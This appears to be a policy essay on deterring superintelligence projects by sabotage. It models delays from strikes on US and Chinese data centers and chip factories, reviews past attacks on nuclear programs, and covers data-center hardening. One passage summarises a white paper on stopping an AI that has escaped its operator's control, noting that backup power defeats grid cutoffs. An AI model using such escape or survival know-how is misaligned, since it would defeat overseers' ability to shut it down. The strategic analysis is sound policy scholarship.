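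The illustration also ignores algorithmic progress. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the lower estimate given earlier, and the strike did not slow this progress. The six-month delay would shrink to about three months, and the 3.3-year delay to about 15 months. The actual delays would probably fall between the two sets of figures, because researchers need chips to test new methods and the strike would leave them with fewer.

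### A model of strikes on the United States and China

A quantitative model of kinetic strikes on the two countries replaces these round numbers with forecasts. For a given level of effective compute, such as the amount needed to train a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence, the model calculates how long a strike would delay the first training run of that size.

The model has three main inputs. The first is a forecast of world chip production, which sets the total amount of compute. The second is Epoch AI's data on large clusters, which helps show how each country's share is spread between sites. The third links compute to algorithmic progress, since more chips let researchers run more experiments and let more AI systems help design them. The author estimates China's share of the world's AI compute at about 14 percent, and assumes it will fall to 9 percent by the time of a strike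 as the United States restricts imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips. A strike reduces the compute available from a chosen month onward, and the delay is the gap between the timelines with and without it.

#### Three sizes of attack

The smallest attacks in the model hit either data centers or the chip supply chain. Destroying most of a country's compute would mean hitting a few dozen sites, because developers have put so many of their chips in very large clusters. Yet destroying between 50 and 90 percent of present compute barely changes when the country reaches superintelligence. Each year brings more and better chips than the last, so new chips soon make up for the loss.

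An attack on the supply chain would delay the country by nearly ten times as much at its peak. It would hit the factories that make advanced chips and the plants that join the chips to their memory, of which there are at most ten in total. Attacking only two manufacturers, Taiwan's TSMC and China's SMIC, would still cut off most of the supply. But the delay shrinks as development advances, for the same reason as in the first row of the table. By the time a government has seen convincing evidence of a dangerous model, its rival may have installed nearly all the chips it needs.

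The medium scenario combines the two attacks. This hardly increases the greatest possible delay, but a strike stays effective until later in development. A country that has lost its existing chips depends more on new ones, so losing its factories sets it back more.

In the maximal scenario, the attacker first destroys 90 percent of the country's compute and then 90 percent of whatever the country adds each month. Damaged factories produce few chips, and most of those are destroyed soon after being installed. This causes much longer delays than a single strike. But repeated bombing over months or years would amount to war, and it would make it much harder to negotiate an end to the fighting.

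The author estimates that kinetic sabotage would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence delays a country by at most three years in any scenario. A strike on both data centers and the supply chain would involve several dozen targets, some with several buildings. The author concludes that strikes on compute could postpone superintelligence but could not keep a determined state from building it.

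#### Handing the surviving chips to one project

The attacked country could shorten the delay by nationalizing its remaining compute. In the model, the government gives nine tenths of the surviving chips and of all later deliveries to the leading developer, which then stops serving customers and uses all its compute for AI research. This nearly eliminates the delay from the medium attack.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the leading developer owns 30 of the country's 100 units of chips. In the model, such a company normally spends 37 percent of its compute on customers, which leaves about 19 units for research. A strike then destroys 90 of the country's units, including 27 of the developer's. If each company keeps its remaining chips and the developer spends the same share on customers, it has only about two units left for research. If the government instead gives the developer nine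 of the ten surviving units for research, its research compute falls by about half instead of 90 percent.

A weaker attack could even help the project it was meant to stop. If China blockaded Taiwan but left American data centers alone, the US government might become alarmed and give the leading developer 90 units instead of its current 19. The developer would then have almost five times as much compute for research as before the blockade, at least until the shortage of new chips began to matter.

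This is close to the best case for the defender. In the model's example, the takeover happens in the same month as the attack, before companies have had much chance to resist it in court or reorganize their software. Chips scattered across many owners' sites would also work together less well than a cluster built for one training run. And the country would lose the commercial services those chips had provided, while facing a war or the threat of one.

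#### Which assumptions matter most

| Assumption | Probable effect if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The attacked state pays whatever it takes to keep building on schedule | Longer delay |
| AI systems speed up AI research more and more | Longer delay |
| Better methods work as well on small clusters as on large ones | Longer delay |
| One project can quickly use nearly all the surviving chips | Longer delay if the state nationalizes them |
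| The attacker destroys the share of chips it intended to | Shorter delay |
| Damaged factories stay closed for years | Shorter delay from supply-chain attacks |

The first assumption shortens the delays the most. The model assumes a government that would keep racing despite the attack and replace private money if investors fled. A less determined government, or one whose voters had never wanted the data centers, might take much longer to rebuild or might give up. The model can't be used to predict which kind of government an attacker would face. The nearest historical evidence comes from strikes on nuclear sites.

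The third assumption is doubtful too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, discussed earlier, found that the biggest improvements in methods give larger gains at larger scale. If so, a country reduced to a tenth of its compute would get less out of new methods than the model implies, and would take longer to recover. The errors in the last two rows would instead make the delay shorter than the model implies. The model takes the percentage of compute destroyed as given, regardless of how hard it would be to destroy that much in a nuclear power with air defenses.

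The model covers only two very large targets, so its conclusions fit MAIM better than a treaty like MIRI's. A coalition enforcing a worldwide ban might face one small country with a single forbidden cluster. Members who controlled the chip supply could refuse to replace the destroyed chips, and deliveries might stop almost completely. Algorithmic progress would then be the country's main way to recover. At a threefold improvement each year, it would make up for the loss of nine tenths of the chips in about 2.1 years, if the country could learn the new methods or discover them itself. This supports MIRI's decision to restrict some algorithmic research as well as hardware.

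### Attacking chip factories

The supply chain is the most valuable target in the model because so few companies can make advanced chips or the equipment for making them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), which tries to estimate how a major war would affect AI progress, notes that specialists at single locations make some critical components, such as parts of the machines that print circuits onto chips, and suggests that rebuilding after a war could take many years. It also predicts that losing thousands of AI experts to death, military service or evacuation would set the field back by years, a delay that a count of destroyed chips would not include.

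Factories can stop working even if nobody bombs them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chair, said that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would leave the company's plants inoperable, and that "nobody can control TSMC by force." A distant war can also affect production. Epoch AI considered what would happen to AI if the 2026 war in Iran kept the Strait of Hormuz closed for many months. Higher energy prices could make chip plants and data centers harder to power, and a helium shortage could disrupt chip making.

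But TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, so a strike on them would attack a third party to slow down the United States. It would also cut off chips for many products unrelated to AI. Few governments would see that as a limited response to crossing a red line on AI research.

Attacking TSMC would also damage China's own AI industry, which depends heavily on Nvidia chips that TSMC makes and that reach Chinese developers through legal sales or smuggling. The United States could attack SMIC without hurting its own supply in the same way. China would also have to destroy more data centers than the United States would, across an ocean, with forces less able than American ones to fight far from home. The model's author therefore considers a preemptive Chinese strike almost infeasible, and adds that a proportionate American reply would leave China even further behind.

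As with cyberattacks, China would have the stronger motive to strike but the weaker means. However, China may need a shorter delay than the author has in mind. If the United States leads by six months, an attack that costs it a year while leaving China's own work intact would put China six months ahead. China would then have to prevent an American counterstrike on its much smaller stock of chips, or both countries would be delayed.

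### The Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers

Data centers have already become targets in a war. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at military bases and civilian infrastructure around the Middle East. On March 1, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Iranian drones damaged three facilities belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing business. The attacks damaged the buildings, interrupted their power, and set off fire suppression systems, whose water caused further damage.

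Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, who teach at the US Naval War College, write in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that damage to the three sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, disrupted services to banks, payment platforms and other organizations. A month later another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Meta, legitimate military targets.

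These attacks were not meant to enforce a ceiling on AI. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards, an elite branch of Iran's armed forces, attacked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Vogt and Kollars also see the strikes as a way to punish American companies and their customers and to threaten more damage if Iran didn't get its way. In the terms used earlier, this is mostly deterrence by punishment.

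The strikes show that a country with far weaker armed forces than the United States can damage large commercial data centers, at least when they are close to its territory. They also make it harder to argue that governments would regard such buildings as off limits. But neither Brookings nor the Modern War Institute says how long services were down, so their accounts are better evidence that data centers are vulnerable than that an attack would cause a long delay. An AI developer that loses a week of computing may hardly have to change its annual plans, even though a data center failure becomes an emergency for a bank within minutes.

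The United States and China keep most of their data centers on their own territory, which Vogt and Kollars think will protect them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks." An American developer that trained its best models in the Gulf would give up some of that protection. A rival could attack the project without striking the American homeland, so its threat to do so would be easier to believe. The strikes in the Gulf have not fully scared investors away from the region, where energy is cheap, and Saudi Arabia and Oman still plan sites that will draw several gigawatts.

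### Why cutting the power may not be enough

Attacking a data center's electricity supply might not stop it from running, because data centers normally have batteries and large generators for blackouts. Such an attack might seem milder than bombing the data center, since it would leave the chips intact and could perhaps be done without killing anyone at the site.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in the Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, from the perspective of American officials who need to stop an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. They arrange the possible responses in six steps, from monitoring the system to cutting off its grid power. They call the last step "at best a weak backstop," partly because on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events that disconnected them from the grid.

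Their case differs from a foreign attack partly because much of the paper concerns legal obstacles, which would not stop a state that had already decided to use force. The paper also deals with data centers that run finished models, whereas a ceiling is usually meant to prevent the training of new ones. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect. An attacker trying to stop an existing model would therefore have more possible targets, and be less sure of them, than one trying to interrupt its training.

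The evidence about backup power is still relevant, because generators work the same way regardless of who cuts the grid connection. But they need fuel, so they protect a site better against a short outage than a long one. A developer also might not buy enough generators to run a whole training cluster, since it can pause a training run and resume from a saved copy. A blackout would then delay that developer by the length of the outage and perhaps a little more.

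Some developers are also relying less on the public grid. Brookings reports that American developers are building power plants beside their data centers faster than their peers in most other major economies, mainly because a new grid connection can take years. The developers of a proposed campus in rural Utah want to give it its own nine-gigawatt gas power station, fed by a dedicated pipeline. Cutting the regional grid would not cut power to such a site. But the power station would itself be a large, fixed target, and losing it could leave the data center without power for much longer than an ordinary blackout would.

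### Burying and dispersing AI projects

A developer that expected an attack could harden its project in advance. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground sites, drone jammers, and air defenses among the options. These are available but costly, and Brookings doubts they would reliably protect a data center from long attacks by swarms of cheap drones or from damage to its power supply.

#### Going underground

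Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centers are too large and too hot to bury. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site that draws a gigawatt must get rid of about a gigawatt of heat. AI hardware packs this heat into a small space. According to Vogt and Kollars, a rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors, and some larger data centers use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. A bunker could protect the racks, but its power and cooling equipment would still need some connection to the surface.

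Burying data centers would also slow a developer down in a race. As noted earlier, the capacity of the largest AI data center has been doubling every seven months. If building underground took two years longer, the largest surface site would grow about elevenfold in that time at that rate. A developer that buried all its data centers would be safer from bombs but might never catch up with rivals that built on the surface.

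A country would not have to bury everything. A small shelter could hold backups of the weights and code, and algorithmic progress would gradually make a buried training cluster more practical. In the earlier example, a run that needs all of Colossus 2 today would need about 41,000 H100-equivalents after three years if algorithms became three times more efficient each year. At Colossus 2's present energy efficiency, these would draw about 35 megawatts, which is much easier to cool underground than a gigawatt. Burial is a poor defense for the largest projects of 2026 but could become a good one, especially for a country willing to work at less than the frontier's full scale.

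#### Spreading the chips out

A developer could also divide its chips among many sites. It would take 21 data centers of 50 megawatts each to match the capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle site. An attacker would then need many successful strikes to stop a training run, where one could have been enough before. If the other sites could continue the run without it, losing a single site would lengthen a 90-day run by only about four or five days.

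Spreading training across distant sites slows communication between chips, which must repeatedly share the changes they have made to the model's weights. Developers can let each site work alone for longer between exchanges, but the model may then learn less from the same amount of computing. If distributed training were 20 percent less efficient, a 90-day run would take about 112 days. The threat of attack alone could therefore add a few weeks to each run by persuading the developer to spread out.

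Dispersing a project from one enormous site to 21 smaller ones would make it harder for inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies to tell what it was doing, and false alarms would probably become more common. An attack would also put more communities at risk.

Burying or dispersing a developer's buildings would not protect the factories that supply its chips. A developer still building up its stock of chips would therefore remain exposed to an attack on its suppliers. These measures would help most if the developer already had enough chips to carry on without further deliveries.

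### When to strike, and what the time is worth

A strike would do the most damage before its target had many chips, when the supply chain mattered most and there were fewer data centers to hit. But at that stage there would be little evidence that the project was dangerous. The model's author finds it hard to imagine any government bombing AI infrastructure so early. China would consider a strike only if it believed that the United States was on the verge of superintelligence and would use it to disempower China, and that China could withstand American retaliation.

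This makes the choice of red line more important. A line drawn at intelligence recursion would trigger an attack late, when the rival had already installed most of its chips and a strike on the factories would achieve the least. MIRI's line, at the production or concentration of chips, would trigger an attack earlier, when it could achieve much more, but would require governments to use force on weaker evidence of danger.

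Even a delay of two or three years could be valuable. If superintelligence were likely to escape its makers' control, safety researchers could use the time to look for better methods. Governments could use it to negotiate. The model's author suggests that China might threaten strikes to win inspections that made secret American projects harder, and that it would then have to accept inspections itself. A nuclear-armed country without AI infrastructure might also threaten both superpowers to gain a say in negotiations before either of them built superintelligence.

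A delay achieved by bombing would be harder to use well. The attacked country would have a new reason to see AI as a matter of survival. It might move its best researchers into secret, fortified facilities under military control and prioritize capabilities that could defeat the attacker. Cooperation on safety would suffer, and outsiders would know less about the project. The attack would also make any superintelligence the country built more likely to be hostile, which may be the outcome the attacker most feared.

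The author therefore recommends more research on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder and on measures that do less harm to later negotiations. Cyberattacks or economic sanctions might still discourage a government that could survive the loss of its data centers, though the model doesn't test this. The model also doesn't rule out that kinetic strikes could deter a government that feared the economic damage and the war more than the lost time. That would be deterrence by punishment, and its success would depend on what the target's leaders were willing to endure.

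## What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to enforce a ceiling, but states have attacked nuclear programs for similar reasons. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts." They wrote this in September 2025, three months after American and Israeli aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The effects of those strikes are somewhat clearer now. Three older cases are also useful, including one in which the United States considered an attack and decided against it.

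| Case | Target | What the attacker knew | Effect on the program | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | None, because the United States held back | The test site, but not which material the bomb would use | None | First nuclear test in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | The Osirak reactor | The reactor's location and progress, but not Iraq's plans for it | Loss of the reactor | A larger, secret program using a slower method |
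| Syria, 2007 | A reactor near Deir ez-Zor | What was inside the building | No known replacement | Denial, without retaliation |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Enrichment plants and related sites | The declared sites in detail | About six months added to the time needed for a bomb, by US estimates | Missile attacks and an end to inspections at bombed sites |

### China, 1963–64

In the early 1960s, American officials expected China to test a nuclear weapon within a few years. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the resulting debate from declassified documents. Military planners considered options from covert sabotage to air strikes. In July 1963, President John F. Kennedy asked Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union would join or tolerate an attack. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, showed no interest. In September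 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers rejected an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and China exploded its first bomb a month later.

A State Department analyst, Robert Johnson, had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would make little difference to a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. He also argued that an attack would do serious political damage, could start a wider war, and would probably only postpone the bomb, since China could rebuild and the United States could not be sure of finding every site. This last doubt was justified. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they thought was not ready. Bombing the suspected plutonium plant would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

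Hendrycks and colleagues mention the episode as an example of how far a worried government might go. But the United States stopped at planning, even though China had no nuclear weapons yet. That counts against the prediction that a great power will always sabotage a threatening project. MAIM's proponents could answer that a few Chinese bombs never threatened to make the United States defenseless, whereas superintelligence might. The comparison therefore depends on whether leaders believe they could tolerate a rival's success, as American leaders believed they could in 1964.

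### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France in the 1970s and was building it near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed the reactor before it contained fuel, which avoided spreading radioactive material. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel had good information about the building and its schedule but much less about whether Iraq could have secretly made plutonium there while French technicians were on site and international inspectors were visiting.

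France never rebuilt the reactor, so the raid achieved its immediate aim, but its effect on Iraq's ambitions is harder to judge. Using new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that before the raid, Iraq had been moving toward the option of a bomb but had no organized weapons program. The attack prompted Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. With the reactor gone, Iraqi scientists turned to enriching uranium, which was harder and took longer. According to a commonly repeated estimate from former participants, the staff grew from several hundred to about 7,000. Within a decade, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

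She concludes that the raid slowed the technical work but made Iraq more determined to do it. A history of a single country can't establish what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. He was at war with Iran, which gave him another reason to want a bomb, and he might have ordered a weapons program even without the raid. But the timing and the Iraqi sources make it hard to describe Osirak simply as a raid that stopped a bomb.

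Secrecy also made Iraq's program much harder to attack again. When the Gulf War began in 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey*. After the war, United Nations inspectors found more than 20. Weeks of bombing had failed to end the program, but inspections backed by Iraq's military defeat ended it.

### Syria, 2007

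In early 2007, Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria, showing a reactor like the one North Korea had used to make plutonium. American analysts were highly confident that it was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, since they had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no sign of work on a bomb. President George W. Bush declined an Israeli request to destroy the reactor. Israel destroyed it on September 6, before it started up.

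Syria denied that the building Israel had bombed was a reactor, cleared away the ruins and put up another building on the site. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018. Its silence helped President Bashar al-Assad avoid retaliating, since he could pretend he had lost nothing important.

Syria has no known replacement for the reactor Israel bombed. Of the three countries attacked, Syria is the best example of a lasting success, but conditions were unusually favorable. The target was a single building, Israel had photographs of its interior, and Syria needed foreign help to build another. Syria then fell into civil war in 2011, which would have made a second attempt difficult even without the raid. Secrecy also contributed to the success, whereas MAIM's proponents want states to declare their red lines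 openly and make their readiness to attack common knowledge.

### Iran, 2025–26

The attackers knew far more about Iran's declared nuclear sites than Israel had known about Iraq's intentions, because the IAEA was inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. In May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would probably need less than a week to enrich enough of this uranium to weapons grade for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

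Iran would still have had to build the weapon, and American intelligence agencies assessed in 2025 that it was not doing so. President Donald Trump said that Tulsi Gabbard, his director of national intelligence, was "wrong" about this, CBS News reported. But Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to make a bomb. By the definitions given earlier, the attack was therefore preventive, although Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption.

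Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) notes that Israel lacked weapons that could reach Iran's deeply buried facilities. The United States joined on June 21, using more than 125 aircraft and about 75 precision-guided weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. These included the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal, which had never been used in combat. Iran fired missiles at Israel and later at an American air base in Qatar, but it gave warning of the attack on the base, apparently to limit the conflict.

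#### How long a delay?

Estimates of the setback ranged from a few months to many years. The last row of the table comes from unnamed sources quoted in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, and the other rows come from Davenport.

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | "Maybe a few months" | Setback to the nuclear program |
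| Grossi, June 2025 | A "matter of months" | Time until Iran could resume enrichment |
| Gabbard, June 2025 | "Years" | Time to rebuild the three sites the United States hit |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | "Many years" | Setback to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | One to two years | Setback to the nuclear program |
| US intelligence agencies, after the strikes | Nine months to a year, up from three to six months | Time to build a bomb if Iran decided to |

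Some of these estimates are compatible, since Iran could have resumed enrichment in a small workshop within months and still needed years to rebuild its main plants. The Israeli commission's figure and the Defense Intelligence Agency's are much harder to reconcile, and both governments had political reasons to call the attack a success. The last row is the most useful because it compares the same quantity before and after the strikes. It took the air forces of two countries to raise both ends of that range by six months, the minimum delay IAPS would count as a successful attack on an American AI project.

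Such an estimate measures how fast Iran could advance its nuclear program, but Iran may have chosen not to. American and Iranian officials both said in 2026 that enrichment had not resumed, according to the Congressional Research Service. If so, the strikes had halted enrichment for well over a year. Killing scientists may also have set Iran back further than the official timeline suggests. David Albright, a former inspector whose institute studied Stuxnet, told reporters that although knowledge can't be bombed, "know-how certainly can be destroyed".

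The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, beginning a much larger war. Two months later, American intelligence had not changed its estimate of nine months to a year. The war was partly meant to prevent an Iranian bomb, but nuclear facilities do not appear to have been a primary American target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026). The IAEA confirmed damage to buildings at the entrance to the underground plant at Natanz, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*, and Israel hit a uranium-processing facility in March. But Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of Iran's program, told reporters that the remaining nuclear material was probably too deep for American bombs to reach, so officials considered sending in troops to seize it.

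In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on enrichment, and American intelligence estimated that it would then need about a year to build a weapon. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. The 2025 strikes thus returned Iran to roughly the position the agreement had put it in, but without the inspections. But the agreement depended on both governments staying in, and some of its limits were due to start expiring in January 2026.

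#### Conflicting assessments since the strikes

American officials have given conflicting accounts of the damage and of what Iran did next. In written testimony to the Senate in March 2026, Gabbard said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it, as Hall and Schneid (2026) reported in TIME. At the hearing, she said that Iran had been trying to recover and still intended to rebuild, according to Al-Monitor (2026). John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, told the senators that Iran was continuing its nuclear development, according to Jewish Insider (2026). One of the administration's strategy documents says that the strikes "significantly degraded" the program and another says that they "obliterated" it, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs* notes.

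The IAEA makes no firm claim about what the attacks achieved, because Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. The day before the 2026 war began, the agency said it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were doing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Iran's foreign minister said in March that the uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. In November, the agency still could not locate the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

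The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing began, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The attack thus prevented an inspection from which the attackers' governments would have learned more about the program.

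Meanwhile, two sites have raised new suspicions. According to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026), a report in September 2026 raised alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike. In late November, Albright's institute described a second fortified site, at Behjatabad, where digging began about six months after the first strikes. The institute said the site might be for missiles but could not rule out a nuclear purpose, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in Arabic.

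None of this proves that Iran has started a secret weapons program like the one Iraq started after the Osirak raid. In June 2026, Iran signed a memorandum with the United States reaffirming that it would not develop nuclear weapons, but the agreement soon collapsed. Outsiders learned the full extent of Iraq's program only ten years after the raid, so it is too early to conclude that Iran has reacted differently.

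### What larger samples show

Four cases could easily give a misleading picture. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) presents a larger dataset, covering every instance the researchers could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It compares these statistically with cases in which states left a nuclear program alone. States were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, if they had already fought the country with the program, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged.

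All three conditions fit the United States as a possible attacker of China, since the two fought in the Korean War, but the second does not fit China as a possible attacker of the United States. The conditions apply only loosely here, because the study combines attacks with deliberations that did not lead to one, such as the American debate of 1963–64, so a state that meets all three may still not attack.

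*Attacking the Atom* (2011), by the same two researchers, examined whether the targets of past attacks, including Nazi Germany, Iraq and Syria, would otherwise have come closer to a nuclear bomb. Some attacks had delayed the target's program, but the study found only limited grounds for expecting future ones to succeed. Many of the attacks took place during wars that had begun for other reasons, which makes their effects hard to separate from those of the fighting.

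Too few attacks have occurred to estimate the average delay precisely, and attackers do not choose their targets at random. Nobody knows whether, on balance, this selection makes bombing look more or less effective than it would be against other programs. Past results will overstate its effectiveness if attackers mostly choose programs they expect to be easy to destroy, and understate it if they mostly attack the most determined governments.

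### What carries over to AI

None of the four countries had nuclear weapons when the United States or Israel considered attacking it. A closer precedent for MAIM is the Soviet Union's interest in striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, when China already had a small arsenal. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react, but no attack followed. The United States and China now each have nuclear weapons that could survive a strike and be used to retaliate, so success against Iraq and Syria is weak evidence that either country would bomb the other's data centers.

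Fissile material (uranium or plutonium) is also a narrower bottleneck than computing power, because a bomb needs kilograms of it however skilled the designers are. The attack destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. The United States has dozens of large data centers, so an attack of the same size would remove a smaller share of its AI computing power, and new chips and better algorithms would make up the loss sooner.

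The surviving uranium in Iran resembles a developer's model weights. Both are valuable and easy to move, but neither is enough alone, since Iran needs centrifuges to enrich the uranium further and a developer needs chips to run the model. Unlike uranium, however, weights can be copied, so an attacker could be even less confident of destroying every copy of a model than the United States was of destroying Iran's stockpile.

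Iran's enrichment plants belonged to the state, while private companies own most American data centers and use them to serve customers in many countries. Attacking those data centers would therefore harm more people with no connection to the forbidden work. However, private investors might refuse to pay for rebuilding. Saddam could order thousands of people into a secret program without persuading any shareholders, but an AI developer would have to persuade its shareholders unless its government took over the project.

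Other features make AI projects more vulnerable than nuclear ones. A frontier data center is larger and easier to see than an enrichment plant. Iran could put the Fordow plant inside a mountain because centrifuges need little space or power. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. The equipment is also scarce. Few countries could replace frontier chips without Taiwan, just as Iraq could not replace Osirak without France. But Iraq responded by choosing a method that relied less on foreign suppliers, and a country cut off from the best chips might use worse ones or put more effort into algorithms.

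A six-month delay could also matter more in AI. It made little difference to Iran's rivals because they already had far stronger armed forces and wanted to prevent an Iranian bomb permanently. In a close AI race, the same delay could change who came first. But the trailing developer would gain as much from a strike whether the leader was about to start a recursion or was only selling ordinary services, so it would have a reason to attack even if nobody had crossed the red line.

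Iran's treatment of inspectors is the worst sign for MAIM, whose proponents hope that the threat of attack will lead states to accept inspections. After the June 2025 strikes, Iran's parliament barred cooperation with the IAEA until the country received assurances that its facilities and scientists would be safe. Iran let inspectors back into some undamaged sites that autumn but not into the bombed ones, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Because both rounds of bombing followed IAEA findings about its program, Iran has since accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. An AI developer might similarly fear that inspectors would help a rival choose its targets.

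A threat that never had to be carried out might avoid this problem. After an attack, however, the attacker would have less information for deciding whether to strike again than it had the first time. In November 2026, the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

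## Whether the target would believe the threat and give way

MAIM's proponents hope the threat of attack will persuade developers to hold back, so that governments rarely have to carry it out. Their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says that states expecting sabotage "may be deterred from pursuing unilateral power altogether." Whether a government gives way depends on how likely it thinks an attack is to stop its project, and on what it would gain or lose by doing so.

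### The target's choice

Suppose a government is deciding whether to race for superintelligence after a rival has threatened to stop it. Its choice depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that sabotage stops the project.
- *G* is the gain if the project succeeds.
- *K* is the cost of the project.
- *C* is any punishment the attacker adds, such as damage to targets unrelated to AI.
- *V* is the value of stopping, including anything the rival offers in return.

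The government pays *K* whatever happens. It gets *G* if the project survives, and suffers *C* if sabotage stops it. On average, racing is better than stopping if:

(1 − p)G − K − pC > V

Suppose a government would gain 100 if its project succeeded, racing costs 5 either way, and sabotage has a 90 percent chance of working. The government faces no added punishment for racing and gets no reward for stopping. Racing then has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, while stopping has a value of 0, so the government races even though it will probably fail. Only the relative sizes of these numbers matter.

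| Change to the example | Value of racing | Value of stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | Race |
| Sabotage is 96% likely to work | −1 | 0 | Stop |
| The attacker adds a punishment of 6 | −0.4 | 0 | Stop |
| The rival offers a reward of 6 | 5 | 6 | Stop |
| The gain is only 40 | −1 | 0 | Stop |
| The gain is 1,000 | 95 | 0 | Race |

The government in the original example would stop if the punishment exceeded about 5.6, or if stopping were worth more than 5. These amounts are small because the race will probably fail and is therefore worth little to the government. If the gain from success were 1,000, the punishment would have to exceed about 106.

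#### When stopping costs as much as an attack

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a believable threat would make a state halt its AI program. They argue that halting would bring "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja), because the state loses its program either way.

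In the example, a government that races and fails ends up without superintelligence, just like one that stops, and is worse off only by the 5 it spent. Without punishments or rewards, the government therefore races whenever its expected gain, (1 − p)G, is greater than the K it spends on racing, where p is the chance that sabotage works. To deter it, sabotage must be more than 95 percent likely to work, or more than 99.5 percent if the gain is 1,000.

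MIRI reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of deterrence by denial. Threatening to make a project fail may not deter a country unless failure is almost certain, and MIRI expects sabotage only to delay an AI project. A country whose project was delayed would still get most of the benefit unless another country finished first. To deter it, the deterring state would then have to threaten broader punishment, which MIRI considers far more likely to escalate out of control.

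The timing of the threat matters too, because a government deciding whether to continue should count only the money it has not yet spent. If it has already spent four fifths of its budget, *K* falls from 5 to 1, and sabotage must be more than 99 percent likely to work to deter it. This is a disadvantage of drawing the red line at an intelligence recursion, which would probably come late in a project.

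However, being bombed can leave a government worse off than stopping would. A government that gave up a recursion could keep its data centers and use them for ordinary AI, which MAIM permits, whereas a missile strike would destroy them. That loss is part of *C*, and in the example it would change the decision if it exceeded 5.6. The RAND objection is therefore stronger against tampering that ruins a training run than against a strike on the buildings.

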